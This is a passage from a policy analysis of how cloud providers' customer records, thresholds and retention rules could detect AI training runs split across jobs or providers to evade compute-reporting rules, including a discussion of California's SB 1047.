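Seferis and Fist report no experiment that could settle such questions. They support their claims by reasoning through each kind of structuring, and they give no error rate or values for B and D. A provider could easily test part of the proposal by applying the rate limit to its past billing records and counting how many ordinary customers the limit would flag.

### The customer identifier

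Algorithm 2 takes a customer identifier as its input and has no step for establishing that two accounts belong to the same customer, so somebody must already have done this. In the example, if the three providers each know the customer by a different name, the algorithm runs three times and never calculates the total of 1.2 × 10^26. The rate test still flags each job, but the jobs appear to come from three unrelated customers.

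Seferis and Fist derive the identifier from A3. They point to the account details that cloud providers collect, and conclude that providers "can essentially know which customer runs which workloads". Providers do know which account runs a workload, but it is much less certain that they know which organization is behind the account, since account details are the records a customer can falsify most easily.

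If each provider issues its own customer numbers, those numbers can't link accounts across providers. A company registration number, used by all of them, would link accounts held by the same company, but it would miss two companies with the same owner unless the providers also recorded the beneficial owner. Replacing names with identifiers protects customers' privacy when providers share records, but someone still has to collect and check the underlying identities first. The providers would then need a way to match those identities without exchanging customer lists.

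The parallel check suggests another way to link accounts. If two jobs constantly exchange large amounts of data, that is evidence that they belong together, whoever owns the accounts. As written, Algorithm 2 looks for such exchanges only among one customer's jobs. To look for them between customers, providers would have to compare the traffic data that Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring. This would add a new type of record showing who communicates with whom, which some customers may consider more sensitive than their compute totals.

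The rate test could make the identity problem smaller by producing a list of customers whose computing is fast enough to matter. An overseer could then start by investigating who owns those customers. This would help with the three consecutive jobs in the example, but not with parallel jobs that are each slow enough to stay off the list.

### The number of capable providers

Seferis and Fist base A1 on the cost of frontier training, which requires specialized equipment, large amounts of electricity and an upfront investment that few companies can afford. They add that the exact number of providers isn't significant. This is true of the arithmetic, since Algorithm 2 can add up jobs from thirty providers as easily as from three. But the number matters more for A4, because any provider outside the reporting scheme can host part of a run that nobody counts.

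By 2026 the market includes both the large general-purpose clouds and specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which mainly rent out AI chips. Tencent's contract with a Japanese cloud company suggests that at least one provider outside the American giants can host a run at the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers each hold around 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world's stock, so many chips are elsewhere. The estimate doesn't show how many companies own those chips or how many of the chips are available to rent, so it can't confirm or refute a limit of ten.

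A1 also counts only the companies that can host a complete run at today's frontier, perhaps fewer than ten. An information-sharing scheme would have to include every provider large enough to host part of a reportable run, and A1 does not estimate that number. It is larger because the frontier is now far above the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. More companies can host a run that just meets the threshold, and still more can host a tenth of one.

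### Data exchange between parallel jobs

Seferis and Fist expect traffic between parallel copies of a model to reveal parallel structuring even when each job is unremarkable. They would calculate the limit D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of times training updates it, then lower the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, involved about 235,000 updates. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes up 2.7 terabytes, so exchanging a full copy at every update would move about 630,000 terabytes. A thousandfold reduction would still leave about 630 terabytes.

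Seferis and Fist consider even this reduced amount of data "very large and detectable". They add that the regular timing of the transfers would make them easier to recognize, and that an ordinary training run exchanges no data with the outside world. An overseer could therefore treat any apparent training job with heavy outside traffic as suspicious.

The last of these points no longer holds, because OpenAI and Google have divided training runs across several data centers. Reliability gives developers another reason to do so. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, simulates chip failures during very large runs. With 2.4 million simulated chips in one tightly connected group, the system spends only 40% of its time on useful work, even if it can continue on fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the same chips into 16 loosely connected groups raises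 the figure to 86%. If developers adopt such methods for reliability, more lawful runs will produce the traffic that Seferis and Fist want to treat as a warning sign.

The traffic is still large, though. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A constant 2 gigabits per second adds up to about 2,200 terabytes in 100 days, which a provider could easily measure. But Google DeepMind also describes these speeds as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. Heavy traffic is therefore weak evidence of a split run unless the provider can also see that another training job is receiving it.

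Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if parallel jobs can train with little or no exchange of data. They mention early research on such training but note that nobody has shown it to work at frontier scale. Detection would be even harder if a developer could use many small jobs instead of a few large ones, and they think hardware attestation may then become necessary. They also acknowledge that if a company releases a powerful model openly, others may be able to remove its safety training cheaply, without any large run to detect.

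### How far low-communication training has scaled

Seferis and Fist gave little weight to low-communication training partly because the experiments that they knew of were small, using models of at most about a billion parameters on four servers. By 2026 several groups had trained much larger models over the internet. The table lists compute estimates for these models, based on the same formula as before.

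| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | about 1,700 times smaller |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | about 350 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 210 times smaller |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | about 3,900 times smaller |

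*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also lists it as the largest its authors know of. 0G Labs (2026), a competing company, claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. Its press release doesn't give the number of training tokens, so the two runs can't be compared on compute.

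The quality of models trained over the internet has improved too. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B scores 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, although Covenant-72B does worse on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the result shows that internet training can produce a competent model, but it is little evidence of whether such training could match the best current models.

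Low-communication training is still less efficient than conventional training, which supports Seferis and Fist. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that, with the same compute, results get worse as the number of separate groups increases. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and that 10,000 groups might need six times the compute of a conventional run. Avraham and colleagues found that Pluralis-8B, which ran mostly on consumer hardware, achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. A developer who splits a run into many small parts would have to rent more compute in total, which would give the overseer more to find.

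In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousand times less compute than frontier models, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. The fastest network it found ran at about 9 × 10^17 operations per second, just under the rate limit in the worked example. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take three and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but thinks these projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

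That forecast concerns groups that pool chips from many contributors. The limits are different for a wealthy developer, who can pay to rent a few large clusters and loses only a modest amount of efficiency by splitting a run among them. Google DeepMind's run across four regions is closer to this case, although the model was small. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a large company could spread a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects companies to build bigger single sites first. None of these projects tried to hide from a regulator, but they show that the technical barrier to parallel structuring is lower than Seferis and Fist assumed, especially for a developer who can afford to rent from several large providers.

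## The view that broad collection adds little against capable evaders

On a third view of split runs, collecting more customer records does little good, because a developer with enough money to rent from several large providers can also pay to hide who is renting. The developers that regulators most want to find would supply false records under someone else's name, so providers would have accurate records only for customers with nothing to hide.

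Most people who make this argument have hackers in mind. In its proposal on cloud customers, the Department of Commerce (2024) took the identity checks from a 2021 executive order on hacking and limited the reports on AI training to models that could help with cyberattacks. The department received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, 2024, *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*). Several commenters drew on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), an industry panel that advises the US president.

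These writers' knowledge of hackers applies only partly to AI training. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon, while a reportable training run takes thousands of chips for weeks or months.

### Stolen and borrowed identities

The committee concluded that making providers verify foreign customers would probably not reduce abuse. Experts told it that state-backed hackers, whom investigators most want to find, are also best able to pass as Americans or break into someone else's account. A rule aimed at foreigners would give them more reason to do so. Some also expected the market for stolen identities to grow to meet the demand.

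Two think tanks made the same point in comments to regulators. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) predicted that hostile customers would use stolen payment details, shell companies and accounts bought from people who had already passed the checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) warned of American "strawman subscribers" and a false sense of security. It preferred programs in which providers watch for abusive behavior, which is closer to Seferis and Fist's technical records than to a longer customer form.

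The evidence behind these predictions is thin. The committee acknowledged that the scale of abuse is poorly documented and that it had received no rigorous studies comparing the possible remedies. One government official told it that the official's side had no data on whether identity checks would help. ITIF asked whether checks would stop Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years. But a hacker who takes over an account inside a victim's network never signs up as a customer, so the case provides little evidence about the value of customer records.

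Some of the critics would also have to pay for the checks. Amazon's chief security officer co-wrote the committee's report, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the officer had acted as a committee member and that the members approved the recommendations unanimously. The Institute for Security and Technology, which does not run a cloud business, reached a similar view, although it too consulted industry.

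### A firm avoiding paperwork

Some developers might split a run just to avoid the cost, delay or publicity of a report. These firms operate under their real names, have bank accounts and are run by managers who want to avoid legal trouble. Such a firm might divide the work between two providers, but it probably wouldn't create a fake customer.

More data would make a big difference when a firm splits a training run across providers under its own name. If providers recorded smaller customers and compared the records, they would find the same company name or registration number on each piece of the run. The committee's warnings about sophisticated impostors don't apply to such a firm.

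Defenders of collecting customer records can reply that most evaders are not states. That claim rests mostly on reasoning, since nobody can count the evaders who succeed. The nearest evidence comes from Tan, who reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted technology through clouds in other countries. Tan describes the rentals as legal and not clandestine, which suggests that even well-connected organizations use ordinary contracts when they can. This evidence doesn't show what they would do if a rule gave them a reason to hide.

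The reply may also be wrong to rely on the number of cases caught. A regulator who fears one secret military project more than twenty late reports will not be much reassured by catching the late reports.

### A funded company using fronts or resellers

A company with more to hide, perhaps because export rules bar it from renting compute, could work through front companies. Asking a front more questions may achieve little if its directors are real people who answer truthfully about themselves. An overseer would need an investigator to find out who pays the directors and who gives them orders.

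Tan suggests applying strict identity checks to companies on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, and to their affiliates, and auditing any that rent more than a set amount of computing power. Limiting the checks to these companies reduces the work, but it catches a front company only if someone already knows of the affiliation. Tan also cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that BIS is already struggling to enforce its controls on physical chips.

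Resellers create a similar gap. They buy computing from a provider and sell it on, so the provider's customer is the reseller. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, objected that providers can't see inside a reseller's systems. NSTAC found that resellers account for a tiny share of total cloud sales, and foreign resellers for even less. That would make them easier to audit, but the figure covers all cloud sales, so it is weak evidence about who resells large clusters of AI chips.

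Stolen accounts are a much smaller problem for AI training than for hacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. But the owner of a stolen account would notice a training bill of tens of millions of dollars. Some providers also say they limit how much computing a new customer can use until the customer has earned their trust.

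These obstacles support the reply that records raise an evader's costs and risks even when they don't prevent evasion. Each front needs money, a plausible history and people who may later expose it. The committee reasoned the same way about providers' existing fraud controls, which it said raise abusers' costs without stopping all of them. Some of those controls depend on identity details. For example, a provider may refuse an account if the mailing address doesn't match the customer's location. The committee considered government-mandated checks much less effective, but it had no data to justify the difference.

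Some evidence suggests that identity details help providers turn away ordinary fraudsters, but only reasoning supports the claim that they would deter a company with tens of millions of dollars to spend. Bryson Bort, a security entrepreneur, told The Record that identity checks add a step for attackers but don't solve the problem alone. Banks' long experience with such checks is a better test than his opinion or the committee's.

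Defenders also argue that records let investigators identify an evader afterwards. Commerce wanted providers to keep customer records for two years after an account closed or was last used, so that law enforcement could consult them. BSA asked for a maximum of 90 days, arguing that stored data attracts thieves and that long retention would annoy allies who value data minimization.

The difference matters for a sequential run. Suppose that, in the earlier example of three 100-day jobs at different providers, a separate front company places each job and closes its account when the job ends. With a 90-day limit, the first provider could delete its records on day 190, before the third job begins on day 200 and the combined total crosses the threshold on day 250. Under the Commerce proposal, the first provider's records would still exist more than a year after the run ended.

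Investigators need a reason to search even complete records. A cyberattack has a victim who can report it, but a secret training run may go unnoticed until somebody uses or releases the model. The committee accepted that attribution after an event is easier than spotting an attacker in advance, though it can be slow and expensive. Industry representatives told the committee that the value of identity checks in such investigations was unproven. The case for attribution is therefore sensible given how investigations work, but there is little evidence for it from the cloud so far.

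### A state

The argument against broad collection is strongest when the evader is a state. A state can issue genuine passports, register real companies and give orders to firms that already have customers. Checking a customer's papers against official records is little help when the state behind the customer controls those records. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that identity requirements would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state actors.

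This argument concerns names, however. A state's front company is still billed for its chip-hours, so a rate test like Seferis and Fist's would flag a fast run regardless of who claimed to own the account. The false name would hinder the overseer at the next stage, when deciding whether the customer's explanation was true or whether two flagged customers were really one.

A state renting from an American provider also risks surveillance regardless of what customer forms require, because US law allows the government to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in other countries for this reason, but admits that information about their use of American ones is limited. Tan also notes that leaving cloud access open may give US intelligence agencies a view of Chinese AI development. If stricter checks drove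 those customers elsewhere, the overseer could end up with more paperwork but lose its view of their AI development.

### The burden on ordinary customers

A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. ITIF pointed out that a foreign customer could otherwise escape the checks by claiming to be American. BSA expected that providers' staff would have to examine documents in many languages and look up the owners of every business customer, whatever its size or risk.

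Most of the people in the resulting files would have no connection to AI training. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer group, listed names, addresses, credit card numbers, telephone numbers and IP addresses among the data providers would have to collect and keep. The Global Network Initiative, a civil-liberties coalition, warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that such collections attract government demands and cyberattacks, and that civil society groups could suffer. One expert told NSTAC that people under authoritarian governments might stop using American services for fear that their own security agencies would obtain the data.

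A breach could even help evaders by supplying some of the false identities that make broad collection less effective. ITIF noted that hackers might target providers to steal scanned identity documents. Evaders could use those documents to pass identity checks elsewhere.

The costs would also fall unevenly. Most members of the i2Coalition, a trade group, are small or medium-sized businesses. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the group complained of a flawed cost analysis and a lack of evidence that the rule would work. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity official, told The Record that similar checks had cost the financial industry billions of dollars. He thought national security might justify the expense but wanted to know whether something cheaper would work as well.

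Much of this burden comes from checking every customer, which AI oversight may not need to do. BSA accepted that know-your-customer rules could play "an important role" if they concentrated on the most capable models, and it suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under its preferred design, large foreign customers would report their own compute to the government, and providers would only check that they had done so. That would spare nearly all ordinary customers, but it would also miss a split run, since no provider would see a customer large enough to check. People who hold the third view can argue that records covering few people miss the pieces of a split run, while records covering many impose a heavy burden even though capable evaders will give false information.

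### Legal limits on the most revealing records

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but argued that the proposed reports would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law generally forbids cloud companies to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA and the Global Network Initiative raised the same objection. Congress could remove this obstacle by adding an exception to the law, so it is less permanent than a constitutional one.

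In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) considers what the Constitution would allow. Lu distinguishes objective measurements, such as how much computing a customer used and how long a training run lasted, from demands that providers inspect private data or judge what a model could do.

| Record | What the government needs under the Act, according to BSA | Constitutional position, according to Lu |
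|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | A subpoena | Mandatory reporting is probably allowed |
| Operations used, dates of the run | A court order, or a warrant if the record reveals the content of communications | Mandatory reporting is probably allowed |
| The customer's encrypted code and data | A warrant | Forced access may be an unconstitutional search |

Lu reasons partly from telephone cases. American courts give less protection to the numbers a person dials than to the conversation, because the phone company records the numbers for its own business. A provider's usage logs look similar. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but it allows required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, as an operation count probably is.

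The 2024 proposal went further and would have required providers to decide whether a model could assist malicious activity. Lu regards that judgment as closer to an opinion than a fact. The major cloud providers also let customers keep their own encryption keys, so a provider might have to write software to access data it had promised not to read. Lu expects that courts would probably treat an order to write such software as compelled speech, and that a broad order would not survive a legal challenge.

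These limits are awkward for detecting disguised training, because the law gives its strongest protection to a customer's code, which could settle whether a supposed simulation is really a training run. Lu concedes that oversight becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. Yet the permitted measurements include most of what Seferis and Fist's method needs, so Lu's distinction helps their case at least as much as it helps the skeptics.

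BSA notes that the Stored Communications Act lets providers give records other than the content of communications to anyone except a government body. On that reading, the law is less of a barrier to providers comparing records on their large customers than to a central government register, although antitrust and foreign privacy laws would still apply.

### Dean Ball's argument against compute thresholds

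Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that compute thresholds can last. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he argues that a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies as computing gets cheaper, so regulators have to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with less compute. Ball observes that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare start-ups may therefore exempt models as capable as the ones that first caused concern.

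Lawmakers limit customer checks to customers above a compute threshold because they know that checking everyone would be a huge burden. Ball argues that in doing so they tell an evader exactly what to stay below. He suggests that splitting a training run into three or four pieces might be enough. He doesn't much worry about OpenAI or other leading companies doing this, but thinks some other developer might.

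Ball expects training across separate sites to improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it. Large companies could spread their demand for electricity, universities could combine their small clusters, and Chinese developers could get more from the chips they have. He said in 2024 that he didn't know, among other things, whether a developer could divide a run among data centers with different owners. Later projects have trained models on many contributors' machines, though still far below frontier scale.

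This is a sound criticism of high thresholds, and Egan and Heim had warned of the same problem. It doesn't show that customer records are useless, because a regulator could respond by recording smaller customers. To rule out that response, Ball needs the commenters' points about cost and false identities. He also objects that attempts to control AI would drive much of its development "into the dark", as in the American war on drugs, but he offers this as an analogy and gives no evidence that reporting rules have had such an effect. He would prefer governments to build institutions that can cope with powerful AI whoever develops it, which is a reason to rely less on detection whether or not it works.

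### Outside the rented cloud

A developer that owns its chips has no compute provider keeping records on it. Amazon Web Services warned the Commerce Department that identity checks could push customers toward foreign clouds or hardware on their own premises, according to Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*. Amazon had a commercial interest in saying so, but an evader who made the same move would leave the overseer with no records to search. Heim and colleagues would extend their scheme to companies that run their own data centers, but this helps only if the overseer knows the data centers exist.

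A simulation Rahman published in May 2026 suggests that large training runs on dispersed, unregistered hardware are feasible, though at higher cost. Rahman favors chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections.

Chip tracking follows the hardware instead of the customer. An authority records who buys advanced chips and where the owners keep them, then looks for chips that have gone missing. Starting is manageable because few companies make the chips, but the authority would have trouble finding chips that changed owners before the records began, and it would miss chips that a foreign state makes for itself. Lu describes a related idea in which on-chip mechanisms let users report how much computing they did and where, without exposing their data.

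Whistleblowers can reveal connections between accounts that the records do not show. Dividing a run among several providers hides its purpose from each of them, but at least some of the developer's engineers must know that the pieces belong together. Such a disclosure is more likely at a company, where a dissatisfied employee can resign and call a regulator, than in a state program, where the same call could lead to prison.

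Inspectors can examine hardware that no customer record mentions if they know where it is and the country lets them in. Chip tracking or a whistleblower might give them an address. If the address is a commercial data center, they will still need the provider's records to learn who was using the machines.

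## How far below the reporting threshold records must reach

When a developer rents its computing, the overseer has to decide which customers are small enough for providers to safely leave unrecorded. Disagreements about minimal data collection are partly about where to set this recording threshold, which is partly a question of arithmetic.

### The recording threshold and the number of parts

A developer escapes every record by dividing a run of C operations into more than C / T equal parts, where T is the recording threshold. To record each of k equal parts, the threshold must therefore satisfy

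T ≤ C / k

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for single jobs. If developers had to record every job at or above that limit, the records would cover a run of 10^26 operations split into up to 100 equal parts, or a run twice as large split into up to 200. They would cover a run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations only if it were split into no more than ten equal parts.

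The number of parts, k, depends on how the provider counts. If it adds up all of a customer's jobs, ten jobs under one account count as one part. If it compares each job with the threshold separately, they count as ten, and the provider detects fewer split runs with the same threshold. The provider needs no new data to apply the threshold to a customer's total.

Unequal parts are harder, because the smallest may go unrecorded. Each unrecorded part is smaller than T, so together they come to less than k × T. If the overseer investigates whenever linked records add up to A operations, it is certain to notice the run when

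T ≤ (C − A) / k

For a run of exactly 10^26 operations, setting the investigation threshold A at 10^26 doesn't guarantee detection, because a single unrecorded part keeps the recorded total below A. The overseer can fix this by investigating at a lower total. Setting A at half the reporting threshold and the recording threshold T at 10^24 guarantees detection of a run split into up to 50 parts, whatever their sizes. This assumes that someone has already worked out which records belong to the same run.

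### Chips, dollars and customers

An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Heim and colleagues assume that a large training run achieves 34% of a chip's theoretical speed. The number of chip-hours is therefore

C / (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 3,600)

The table assumes a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Heim and Egan's late-2023 estimate implies a price of about $5, which would double the costs.

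| Recording threshold | Equal parts of a 10^26 run it covers | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 83 million | $207 million | 38,000 |
| 10^25 | 10 | 8.3 million | $21 million | 3,800 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.83 million | $2.1 million | 380 |
| 10^23 | 1,000 | 83,000 | $0.2 million | 38 |

Heim and colleagues say that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at the same 34% utilization. That fits a chip speed of roughly 630 trillion operations per second, but they don't state the speed they used. A gap this large could put the same customer above the threshold at one provider and below it at another, so a regulator would have to specify the chip speeds and utilization that providers use in the calculation.

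A threshold also needs a time period, because a customer who rents a few chips indefinitely will eventually pass any total. Over the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a run, about 63 H100s (eight servers with eight chips each) running continuously would reach 10^24 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 6,300 chips.

The number of customers who rent that much is much less certain, but Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, gives an upper limit. If customers rented all of those chips in lots just large enough to qualify, about 250,000 customers could each reach 10^24 operations in 18 months, or about 2,500 could each reach 10^26. The true numbers must be far lower, since the largest companies use hundreds of thousands of chips each.

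Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that a threshold at the level of GPT-4 would capture only a handful of models. They expected few AI developers to fall between the very large and the very small. If the same is true of all customers, a regulator could lower the threshold a long way before adding many names. But Marin's open research run, at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, falls in that middle range. So would companies that use large amounts of computing to serve finished models or run simulations, and a provider that totals all use would record them too.

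Even the number of large data centers is uncertain. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run, and add that only an unknown minority contain AI chips. Providers could estimate much better how many customers a threshold would cover by counting their invoices above $2 million and above $20 million. Neither Egan and Heim nor Seferis and Fist report such a count, and without one nobody can say whether a threshold of 10^24 would add dozens or thousands of customers to a provider's files.

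Lowering the threshold also extends identity checks to smaller customers, who may find them harder to afford. Egan and Heim argued that only companies able to absorb the cost would face these checks, since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. That argument is weaker for a university group spending $2 million. Egan and Heim opposed a threshold low enough to monitor all AI models because they thought such monitoring would collect too much information to be useful and burden industry heavily.

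As algorithms improve, a regulator will eventually be unable to cover runs split into 100 parts without also recording small users. If the reporting threshold fell by two-thirds a year, in line with the trend that Seferis and Fist cite, and the recording threshold stayed at a hundredth of it, after two years providers would have to start keeping records at about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. Seven H100s would reach that in 18 months, so providers would have to record a customer who rented one ordinary server for that long.

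Requiring records that cover a run split into ten parts may be a reasonable compromise, at least for parallel structuring, because each extra part makes training less efficient and usually requires another provider or another convincing customer. Sequential structuring has no comparable technical penalty. Seferis and Fist call it the most straightforward and economical kind, since the developer changes only the logistics, but the rate test also helps most against it.

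### California's SB 1047 as a drafted example

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, shows how a recording threshold can end up close to the reporting threshold. Its duties for operators of large computing clusters, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "know your customer" requirements, applied when a customer used computing "sufficient to train a covered model". The bill defined a covered model in two ways:

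- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

An operator that recorded only runs above 10^26 operations would have kept no record of a slightly larger run split into two halves. The bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations supports starting records lower, because the bill's definition of a developer treats fine-tuning at that scale as a form of initial training. Records starting there would cover a run of 10^26 operations split into three equal parts, but not four.

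The bill also set no time period. An operator could have read "sufficient" as describing the hardware, so that a customer who rented a very large cluster for two weeks would count. That reading would have caught many sequential jobs, but the text does not require it, and an operator who wanted to avoid paperwork had a reason to prefer another.

Some undivided runs would also have escaped the duties, which applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version gives the same figure. Reaching that capacity takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, or about half as many at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. By the arithmetic above, 38,000 H100s can complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a cluster could be large enough to train a covered model and still fall outside the definition.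 Heim and colleagues noted the same weakness in Executive Order 14110, which used the same threshold for reporting clusters to the government.

For customers within its scope, the bill listed these records:

- the customer's identity and business purpose
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone contact details
- the IP addresses used for access, with the date and time of each access

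The list does not include the hardware rented, the hours used or the number of operations, so an investigator who wanted to add up several jobs would also have needed the operator's billing records. Beneficial owners are missing too. An operator had to validate a customer's details only if the customer repeatedly used computing at the covered level. A developer that placed each job with a different operator would have been a first-time customer each time, so no operator would have had to validate its details.

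The bill was stricter about retention, requiring operators to keep appropriate records of what they did under the section for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. Seven years is long enough to cover any plausible sequence of jobs, but it doesn't help if the customer never reached the level at which records began. The bill also had no procedure for operators to compare records.

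The Legislature had anticipated that a developer might split a training run among several companies. The bill's definition of a "person" included a group acting in concert, and courts could disregard corporate formalities when affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability. These provisions would have helped a prosecutor who already knew that several companies were training one model, but they gave the operators no way to discover it.

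The penalties for operators were small compared with their contract revenue. A first violation of the record-keeping duties carried a civil penalty of up to $50,000, while a 10^26 run at $2.50 per chip-hour would bring in about $207 million. Later violations could cost up to $100,000 each, capped at $10 million for related violations, and the attorney general could also seek damages or an injunction. Banks neglected their reporting duties for years before 1985, which suggests that a regulator would have had to use those powers to get reliable records.

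One clause deals directly with data minimization. Operators could set requirements that keep unnecessary personal information out of their files, for example by having a corporate customer submit company contact details instead of an individual's. This would make it almost no harder to add up a company's jobs, because the overseer needs to recognize the company and rarely needs to know which employee placed the order.

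### What the other limits do to each kind of structuring

The table treats each limit separately and assumes that the rest of the scheme is generous.

| Limit on the records | Sequential jobs | Parallel jobs | Masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover only foreign customers | Misses any part under a domestic name | Misses any part under a domestic name | Misses the job if the customer is domestic |
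| Record only at the reporting threshold | Misses every part below it | Misses every part below it | Little effect on an undivided job |
| Leave out hardware and hours | Prevents any total | Prevents any total | Removes the upper limit on what the job could be |
| Leave out data sent outside the cluster | Little effect | Removes the main technical link between jobs | Loses one clue about the type of job |
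| Leave out beneficial owners | Hides links between front companies | Hides links between front companies | Little effect |
| Keep each provider's records separate | Prevents a total across providers | Prevents a total across providers | Little effect on a job at one provider |
| Delete records after 90 days | Loses the early parts | Little effect while the jobs run | Little effect while the job runs |

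A size threshold is a better way to limit records than a rule that covers only foreign customers. It exempts far more people from record-keeping, and providers can apply it using their own bills, without asking about nationality. A foreign-customer rule would still require providers to ask every customer where they are from, and it would exempt any part of a run that a foreign developer placed through a domestic company.

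Some fields matter for only one kind of structuring. The volume of data leaving a cluster does little to help detect sequential jobs, which may exchange nothing except a partly trained model at each handover. For parallel jobs, it may be the only sign that two customers are working together. Heim and colleagues note that providers already meter this traffic and sometimes bill for it, so a daily total for each customer would be easy to keep. A list of destination addresses is more sensitive, so a scheme could require it only when the total warrants a closer look.

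Lower recording thresholds and longer retention do little to help detect a training run disguised as another workload under one account, because billing records already show how much compute the job used. Classifiers that try to recognize training from usage data may help detect such runs, but they also produce false alarms.

Sharing records matters most for slow parallel jobs at different companies, and it works only if the records have a common format. Heim and colleagues call standardized reporting "crucial" for checking customers across providers. One reason is that estimates differ on how many H100s it takes to perform 10^26 operations.

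### Retention and the end of the sequence

Suppose a developer trains one model in six consecutive jobs, each lasting three months and using 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The first job runs from 1 January to 31 March 2027 and the last from 1 April to 30 June 2028. The whole run uses 1.08 × 10^26 operations and passes the 10^26 threshold around 21 May 2028.

By then the first job has been over for almost 14 months. If its record is gone, the remaining five jobs total at most 9 × 10^25 operations, and the surviving records cannot show that the run was reportable. The table gives the largest total an overseer could see at any one time, assuming that providers share their records under one identifier and count only computing already done.

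| Time providers keep each record after the job ends | Most jobs visible at once | Largest visible total |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 3 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 5 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 6 | 1.08 × 10^26 |

In this case, a one-year retention limit falls one job short. BSA's proposed maximum of 90 days would leave the overseer with records of at most a third of the run, while the Commerce Department's two years would preserve records of all of it.

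The required period runs from the end of the first job to the day the total crosses the threshold, so it is always shorter than the run itself. Keeping records for 18 months after each job ends is therefore enough for any run that finishes within 18 months. Investigators need some time after that, so two years is a sensible minimum. Catching a developer who took three years would require a longer period, although Seferis and Fist would count that delay as a success.

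Even with early deletion, the rate test would catch each job in this example, because each runs at about twice the limit. An overseer who inspected the first job in early 2027 might discover the whole plan. But if the overseer accepted a plausible explanation from the customer, only the later total would give reason to investigate again.

Long retention can be limited to a small amount of data. To calculate a customer's total compute, the overseer needs an identifier for the customer, the start and end dates, the hardware and the hours used. Providers could keep this summary for two years and delete access logs and detailed chip measurements after a few months.

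### Which limits are expensive

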